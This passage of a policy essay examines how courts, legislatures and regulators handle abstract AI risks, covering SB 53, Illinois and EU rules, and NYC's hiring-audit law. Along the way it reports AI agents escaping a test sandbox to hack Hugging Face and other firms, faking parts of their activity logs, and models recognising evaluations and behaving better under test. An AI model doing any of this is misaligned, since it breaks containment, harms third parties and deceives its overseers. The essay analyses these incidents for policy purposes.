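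The chance that a model will help kill 50 people is closer to an opinion than to a fact like the size of its training dataset. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California objected to a law that made companies report on whether their websites might expose children to harmful material. The court thought this forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could make the same objection to a report on catastrophic risk. California could reply that the developer is describing its own product and precautions, whereas the companies in *NetChoice* had to judge other people's speech. California's argument seems better, but the abstractness of the risk still makes its law somewhat more vulnerable to this objection.

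Developers could also argue that a phrase like "foreseeable and material risk" is too vague. Under the US Constitution, a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened prison sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine an ordinary instance of each crime and then guess how risky it was. But the Court did not object in general to applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone has actually done. A frontier AI law applies its standard to a real model, and courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is a fine and the defendant is a company with lawyers.

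The argument that one state is regulating the whole country has weakened. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. Congress could still override state AI laws by passing its own.

A federal agency with power over frontier models would face closer review than these legislatures do, but it could probably meet the standard in *Ethyl* for some dangers today. It could cite tests in which a model showed a dangerous ability, and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that models can get around their developers' safeguards. It would have to explain how that ability could lead to the harm, admit what it did not know, and say why the restriction was worth imposing anyway. None of the cases on regulators required proof that the harm had already occurred.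 But if the agency offered only a survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction, a judge might well call the risk hypothetical.

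## Checking compliance when the harm cannot be observed

After a rule survives in court, regulators still have to check whether companies obey it. For benzene, an inspector can take an air sample at a factory and compare it with the limit. Nobody can similarly measure the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Laws on abstract risks therefore tend to make regulators check what a company has written down and whether it did what it wrote.

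### When companies have to manage their own risks

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare three kinds of rule:

- A technology-based rule tells companies what equipment or methods to use, such as a particular filter on a chimney.
- A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of benzene in the air, and lets companies decide how to achieve it.
- A management-based rule makes each company study its own risks and write a plan for dealing with them. Usually the company also has to follow the plan.

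Performance targets are practical only if the government can measure the results cheaply, and technology requirements only if companies work in similar ways and don't change much. Management-based rules, a demanding kind of process rule, make the most sense when neither condition holds.

| | Companies are similar and change slowly | Companies differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Government can measure the result cheaply | Technology or performance | Performance |
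| Government can't | Technology | Management |

Meat inspection is one of their examples. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and plants differ too much for one prescribed process to suit them all. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made each plant list what could go wrong at every step, choose the points where it could prevent contamination, set a limit for each point, and keep records showing that it met those limits.

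Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right corner even more clearly than meat does. A laboratory can eventually count the *Salmonella* in a meat sample, but no comparable measurement exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Only a few companies build the largest models, and they work in fairly similar ways, but their methods change so fast that a required safeguard could be outdated within a year. However, protecting a model's weights from theft is much like other computer security, so a regulator could prescribe methods for that part and leave the rest to the company's plan.

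### Why a company might plan badly

Coglianese and Lazer describe the company's decision with four quantities. Planning costs C. Carrying out the plan then brings the company a gain or loss of M, which it learns only by planning. The company expects a penalty of P₁ if it doesn't plan, and P₂ if it plans but doesn't follow through. A company that cares only about money will carry out the plan if M is greater than −P₂.

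If M is positive, the government only has to make companies plan. Massachusetts law requires large users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but doesn't require them to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because buying fewer chemicals saves money.

Precautions against an AI catastrophe are less likely to pay for themselves. Delaying a model costs its developer money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A government then has to make developers write a plan and also make them follow it, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common situation.

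Enforcing the plan can discourage a company from looking for hazards. Suppose a study of its own operations has a 10% chance of saving a company $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, before its cost. If it also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator makes the company spend $2 million to fix, the company loses $100,000 on average and would rather not do the study. An AI developer could have the same reason to test less thoroughly for a dangerous ability, or to write a plan that promises very little.

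### SB 53 from start to finish

California's SB 53 is a management-based rule with some disclosure duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it would then apply, and how it protects the model's weights. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year.

The state does not decide what a good framework contains. The bill set no particular standards for these plans, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the duty is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then be honest about it and stick to it.

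Johnston's group accused OpenAI of failing to do even that. OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as highly capable at hacking. The group claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

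The dispute shows that a plan can constrain a company to some extent even when the company wrote every word of it. But a company in OpenAI's position could rewrite the ambiguous sentence, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework therefore carries the least legal risk for a company.

When the developer releases a model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer doesn't have to involve any. Large developers must also regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, as O'Melveny explains. This may be one of the law's most useful requirements, because companies often have more capable models than the ones they sell. The public will not see these assessments, which are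 exempt from California's public records law.

If something goes wrong, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Brookings. The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of this duty. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

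Since the attack injured nobody, the most plausible ground for reporting it was the law's clause on models that deceive their developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. That is debatable, because the clause exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR, a research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported later that month that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That might have been enough to require a report, but the developer first decides whether to make one.

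The public learned about the attack because the two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also chose what METR could investigate. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May, and that they agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked. A regulator with its own right to investigate would not have had to accept these terms. (California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.)

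Employees could tell the state about problems that their company doesn't report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. That is a significant gap, because many dangerous things a developer could do are legal.

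Finally, the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The limit was $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Several violations could add up to more, and bad publicity might matter more than the fine, but $1 million would not deter a company that wanted to release a model a month early.

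From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents reported to it, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes. If the first summary is nearly empty, readers will not know whether companies had few accidents, failed to report them, or had accidents like OpenAI's that fell outside the definition.

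### Audits in Illinois and fines in Europe

Illinois copied most of SB 53 in its own law, SB 315, and added an audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

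The audits should catch a company that ignores its own plan, but they would do much less about a bad plan, because they test whether companies meet "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a plan that any competent expert would consider inadequate.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Writing soon after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Coglianese and Lazer warned that private auditors probably have some incentive to be lenient with their clients. A state that could read the full reports might notice lenient ones, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted copy. The developer must keep an unredacted copy and send the state a version with the developer's secrets removed.

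The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more power. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The code of practice that many developers follow also requires a company to send the Commission a detailed report on each new model and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators.

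| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | Developer | Developer | Developer at first, but the Commission can intervene |
| Required outside check | None | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators in most cases |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
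| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois deadlines and penalties in the table come from the engrossed version (the text after amendments in one chamber) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The maximum EU fine for the company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

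European duties can be reduced to paperwork too. Each developer still writes its own criteria for when its model is safe enough, and officials have to understand a long technical document well enough to disagree with it. If they can't, their power to reject it will have little effect.

### What happened in the meat plants

The USDA had this problem with food safety plans. It had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could generally check only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest district offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans. The department examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not properly analysed its hazards.

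The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, visited each fish processor about once a year. On about half of these visits, the production line the inspector had come to see was not running, so the inspector could check only the records.

A state with only a few large AI developers should find it easier to review their plans. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States, which had fewer resources for the job, did not. The number of companies is therefore a weak reason for California not to review frameworks before they take effect. A lack of expertise is a better reason, since people who can judge a frontier model's safeguards can usually earn far more at the companies that build the models.

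Despite the bad paperwork, the food rules may well have worked. *Salmonella* became roughly 10 to 60% less common in meat, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these are simple before-and-after comparisons, so something else might explain part of the improvement. In a later paper on environmental rules, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (2005), Coglianese and Nash thought the effects of this approach were too unreliable for governments to use it as their main one.

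Still, the USDA could estimate how well it was doing by testing meat for *Salmonella*. An AI regulator would need an equivalent measure.

### Measuring the risk itself

A regulator could measure what a model can do in a test, what a person can do with the model's help, or how much harm people suffer. The regulator learns more about the danger from each measurement than from the one before, but each takes longer or comes later, and the third comes too late to prevent the harm.

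Biological weapons show how much the first two can differ. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, contains questions about practical problems in a virus laboratory. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The test did not measure whether a novice with such a model could do the work of an expert.

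Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

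This is good evidence that access to a high-scoring AI did not turn novices into virologists, but weaker evidence that it did not help them. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a rough calculation, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than without it, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the rate. A trial would need about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

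So even a bigger trial might leave a regulator unsure, and this one needed a laboratory and a whole summer. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the leading developers had all released newer models. If a law required a similar trial before each release, the results would often arrive after the model's successor.

The trial also measured only one part of the danger. A simple estimate of the extra harm from AI would be:

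extra harm per year = number of people who try × increase in their chance of success × harm if they succeed

Hong and co-authors estimated something close to the middle term, for novices doing safe tasks. Officials would still have to guess the other two. A terrorist group with one trained biologist might also benefit either more or less than a novice.

Test scores are much cheaper and quicker, so developers mostly rely on them. But a test stops being informative once models can do nearly everything in it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said the model had saturated most of its automated tests for whether AI could do AI research independently. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The judgment may have been sensible, but an inspector would find it hard to check.

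Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and co-authors showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, not far below the 92% for people. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in tests was partly a result of recognizing them.

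Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers might have asked in the wrong way or the model might have held back. Thorough testing can also be dangerous. KQED reports that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure accurately how well they could hack. The attack demonstrated that ability.

### New York City's hiring law

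If the main obstacle to enforcement is that regulators can't observe the harm, a rule about a measurable harm should be much easier to enforce. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is such a rule. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

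The audit is mostly arithmetic that anyone with the data can do. If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 18 / 30, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The harm has happened before, and the victims are identifiable.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to applicants that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city interpreted this phrase narrowly, so an employer can decide that the law does not apply if a manager also looks at the applications and gives the tool's score no more weight than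 anything else. The employer does not have to disclose that decision, so outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that uses no such tool.

The city's consumer and worker protection department also did little to look for violations. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few applicants know when software has rejected them. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about such tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department.

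Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for each later day, so a year of violations could cost an employer over half a million dollars. But employers had little reason to expect a fine, and publishing an audit could give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that fails the audit.

These problems arose even though an auditor can calculate the harm to two decimal places. They came mostly from the way the duty was designed. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, nobody kept a list of those that used the tools, and enforcement depended on victims who didn't know they had been harmed. The city could fix much of this by making every large employer declare whether it uses screening software.

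In this respect, the laws on abstract risks are easier to enforce. Everyone knows roughly which companies train the largest models, and anyone can check whether they have published a framework. The engrossed Illinois bill would require large developers to register with the state, which would publish the kind of list that New York City lacks.

SB 53's most visible failure also looks like a design problem. If California had required developers to report any unauthorized access to another company's systems, the Hugging Face attack would have had to be reported, and nobody would have needed to measure the risk of catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that even OpenAI now wants a stronger law. In November 2026 the governor proposed wider incident reporting, independent testing and baseline standards set by the state instead of by the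 companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Even with better design, regulators would not know whether the precautions work. If New York City enforced its law properly, it could compare selection rates a few years later to see whether hiring had become fairer. Suppose instead that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and that a well-enforced law lowers it to 0.9%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 91% with it, so regulators would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the law had helped.

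## What the AI laws passed so far show

By December 2026, legislatures had passed enough AI laws to test the claim that rules about abstract risks are harder to enact. A count of the laws by subject seems to support the claim strongly, but the histories of particular laws complicate it.

### Counting the laws

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a fourteen-year-old in Texas, used AI to make nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to get them taken down. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it in May 2025. The Act makes publishing such images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a complaint. It leaves state laws on the subject in place, according to WashU Law's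 *Explicit Images*.

In 2026 Cruz and Klobuchar also tried and failed to agree on a bill about catastrophic risks from frontier models. Congress has passed no law on the subject.

State laws show a similar gap. The deepfake figures below come from Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. The figure for laws on chatbots that act as a friend or partner comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

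| Subject | States with a law | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit deepfakes | 46 | January 2026 |
| Deepfakes in political campaigns | 28 | January 2026 |
| Companion chatbots (2026 laws only) | 14 | July 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 3 | October 2026 |

By late July 2026, 49 states had at least one deepfake law (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*).

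These numbers exaggerate the difference. Ohio has to pass its own law to prosecute people who post faked images there. But once a developer has published a safety framework for California, people in Ohio can read it too, so Ohio gains little by requiring another one. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI calls this a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

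Most deepfake laws also regulate individuals, while frontier laws regulate companies. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 144 state AI laws that year, of which 67 were about deepfakes. Only 28 imposed duties on private companies. California's and New York's frontier laws were therefore about 1% of all the AI laws, but about 7% of the ones that made companies do something. (Other trackers give different totals because they define an AI law differently. Brennen counts 159 for the same year.)

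Frontier bills are also rare. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, or about 12%. In the first half of 2026 they introduced more than 100 companion chatbot bills and enacted 14. Brennen found only "a handful" of frontier bills in the same period, one of which was about to become law. If a handful means five, that is 20%. Once introduced, frontier bills do not obviously do worse than other AI bills, though the sample is too small to prove much and legislators may not introduce bills they expect to fail.

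The December 2025 executive order in which President Trump created the Justice Department's task force also named some kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety. Brennen thinks this may have steered states towards those subjects, so the 2026 figures may partly reflect what the White House would tolerate.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but wanted any regulation to rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

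Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It dropped most of the requirements that companies had found hardest to accept:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do so before training starts | No requirement |
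| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Sellers of large amounts of computation | Must identify their customers | No requirement |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. But SB 53 did add some requirements, such as reports on models that companies use internally.

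If the abstractness of the risk had been the main obstacle, the risk should have become less abstract between the two bills. No AI model caused a catastrophe in that time. The evidence did grow somewhat, since Newsom commissioned an expert report and several developers found that they could not rule out dangerous biological abilities in their new models. But SB 53 was arguably worse on the one specific defect Newsom had named in the first bill, because it too covers only the largest models and it reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue.

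The opposition changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress had all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic had said only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. The simplest explanation for the bills' different outcomes is that SB 53 required much less of the companies.

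This doesn't fully answer the concern that abstract risks are harder to regulate, because their abstractness could be why the duties are lighter. A legislator with no victims to point to will find it hard to defend an expensive requirement, and may offer a cheap one instead. On this view, abstract risks get weaker laws than concrete harms would. Colorado's experience helps test this view, because its law addressed a harm that had already happened to people.

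### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it that December. They removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), and the law takes effect in January 2027.

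Hochul signed the original act even though Trump had signed his order against state AI laws only days before. The threat may have made a close match to California's law more attractive.

Illinois added the annual audits that California had dropped. According to Engine, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315, after opposing similar ones elsewhere. A company that already has to follow a published framework in California would spend fairly little extra to comply with a second, similar law. It may also prefer a single set of requirements across the large states to 50 different ones.

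Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Brennen describes overall progress as slow, and Democrats control every state that has made any.

All three legislatures passed their bills before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. When they voted, nobody had died and no runaway model had hacked a well-known company, so legislators did not need a disaster to act, at least for modest laws.

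### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which xAI challenged in court, covered decisions about housing, health care and other necessities as well as hiring. It was the first broad state law of its kind, but it never took effect.

- **May 2024:** Governor Jared Polis signed the Act despite what he called "reservations". National Law Review reports that he thought it would hamper innovation. It was due to take effect in February 2026.
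- **2025:** Legislators tried and failed to agree on amendments during their regular session. In a special session that August, they postponed the law to 30 June 2026.
- **April 2026:** xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case.
- **May 2026:** The legislature replaced the law, and Polis signed the new version on 14 May.

The replacement drops the requirement that companies prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It mostly gives people information and some rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). So neither version was in force in early December 2026.

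Other states also backed away from broad AI laws. National Law Review notes that Texas's AI bill initially resembled Colorado's, but the version that passed was much narrower. Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's in early 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Brennen calls 2026 a year of "near total collapse" for broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

The harm in this case is real, present and partly measurable, yet the law still shrank much as SB 1047 had. Abstractness therefore can't be the only reason that strong AI laws get weaker. Victims of algorithmic discrimination seldom know about it, so a defender of the original argument could reply that this harm is not very concrete either. That is a fair point about individual cases, but it makes the category of abstract harm very broad. If hiring discrimination counts as abstract, hardly any harm is concrete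 unless people can see it directly.

### The European delay

The EU's AI Act originally gave companies until August 2026 to comply with its rules for most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. AI in products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices, got another year. The technical standards setting out how to comply were late, and many businesses complained about the cost. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

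The Act's rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission got the power to enforce them a year later. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause on both these rules and the rules for high-risk uses. They got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses but none for general-purpose models.

The EU postponed its rules on discrimination and faulty products but kept its rules on systemic risk, the reverse of what one would expect if abstract risks were harder to regulate. But the law that postponed those rules also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had made very large numbers of such images the previous winter. European legislators could evidently still act quickly on a concrete harm when they could vote for a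 simple ban.

### What predicts whether a law survives

The American and European cases fit together better if the strength of a law's duties on business is taken into account:

| | Light duties on business | Heavy duties on business |
|---|---|---|
| **Concrete harm** | Deepfake bans: widespread. Colorado's 2026 law: passed | Colorado's 2024 law: repealed. EU high-risk rules: postponed |
| **Abstract risk** | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: passed | SB 1047: vetoed. Original RAISE Act: weakened. EU rules for general-purpose models: in force |

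The heavy duties ran into trouble in both rows, with one exception. The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing each state's strong law with its weaker successor. In California, New York and Colorado, legislators addressed the same risk with lighter duties, and the governor signed the result. Laws on different subjects are much harder to compare because they also differ in many other ways.

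The number of companies a law covers probably matters too. Colorado's original law would have applied to many employers, lenders and landlords. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that it would impose significant costs on companies with employees or customers in Colorado and lead technology companies to avoid the state. The EU's high-risk rules cover thousands of businesses in very different industries, each of which needs its own standards. Frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen companies. This would help explain why the EU's rules for general-purpose models survived. The Commission already had a finished code of practice, and most of the companies covered were American, so a delay would have helped European business less.

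SB 1047 covered only a few companies, but they were rich enough to fight it hard. The number of companies a law covers therefore matters less than how much it costs them and how well they can organise. People who post faked nudes have no trade association to lobby for them. The platforms that have to take the images down have lobbyists, but several of the largest, including Meta and TikTok, supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

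Organised opposition doesn't always win, either. In September 2026 Newsom signed a bill that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state's chamber of commerce led the opposition, calling the definitions overly broad, and that a federation of labour unions sponsored the bill. Union support may have made the difference. Workers who fear being managed by software already have unions to represent them, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone, and no organisation lobbies on behalf of everyone.

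MultiState observes that legislators have struggled to pass broad AI regulation but have had much more success with narrow laws on deepfakes. A law can be narrow because it bans one act or because it covers only a few companies, as SB 53 does. Breadth, cost and opposition tend to occur together, so half a dozen cases can't show which of them most hurts a bill's chances of passing.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

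The July 2026 attack made part of an abstract risk concrete, so it is a rough test of whether a visible incident makes legislation easier. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left those tests connected to the internet.

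Members of Congress responded within days. On the day OpenAI came forward, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed on 23 July. Work on the FRONTIER Act had begun before this focusing event, since the bill grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors released on 4 June. The attack may have given them a better moment to introduce it.

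The Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, was more clearly a response to the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

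The bill might not cover the attack that inspired it. It applies to systems that a company offers to other people, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model in an internal test. Apparently, a visible incident can get legislators to write a bill quickly, even if that bill would not have dealt with the incident.

State legislatures had little chance to react, since most had finished for the year by July and California's session ended on 31 August. The AI bills that governors signed that autumn were mostly about children and workers. New York, for instance, banned chatbots from claiming to be real people when talking to children and from encouraging children to keep secrets, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. These bills were in progress before the attack, so they are little evidence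 of its effect. In California, Senator Josh Becker has since proposed a law that would make major developers spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

### The September warnings

Washington paid much more attention to catastrophic risk in September, two months after the attack. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

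*Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that until that weekend, much of the debate about AI in Washington had been about data centres and their electricity use. Warnings about something that hadn't happened seem to have had a larger political effect than an actual attack. The attack may have made the warnings easier to believe, but this still counts against the view that politicians respond only to concrete harms.

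The most promising bill was in the Senate, where Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader. WLRN notes that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier version in 2023, so this effort also predated the attack. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government auditors could have tested the models themselves. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

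Thune said guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, though he wanted a "light touch". But President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thought the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. A group of 107 House Democrats asked him, without success, to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

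On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The same day, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. AP describes it as mostly voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of regulation later.

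The administration had been willing to act on abstract risks when it could do so alone. In June it had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. Trump said that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and he wanted to decide how to use it. The fact that nobody had been hurt yet was therefore not his only objection.

In March the White House had also told Congress what it wanted in an AI law. According to AP's summary, the list covered protecting children, keeping electricity prices down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. It did not include catastrophic risk. That omission is some of the best evidence that abstract risks are at a political disadvantage, even if the administration had other reasons to avoid the subject.

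### The fight over state laws

The federal bills also became part of a dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws. In 2025, Republican senators tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. Trump's executive order that December directed officials to look into withholding broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered onerous.

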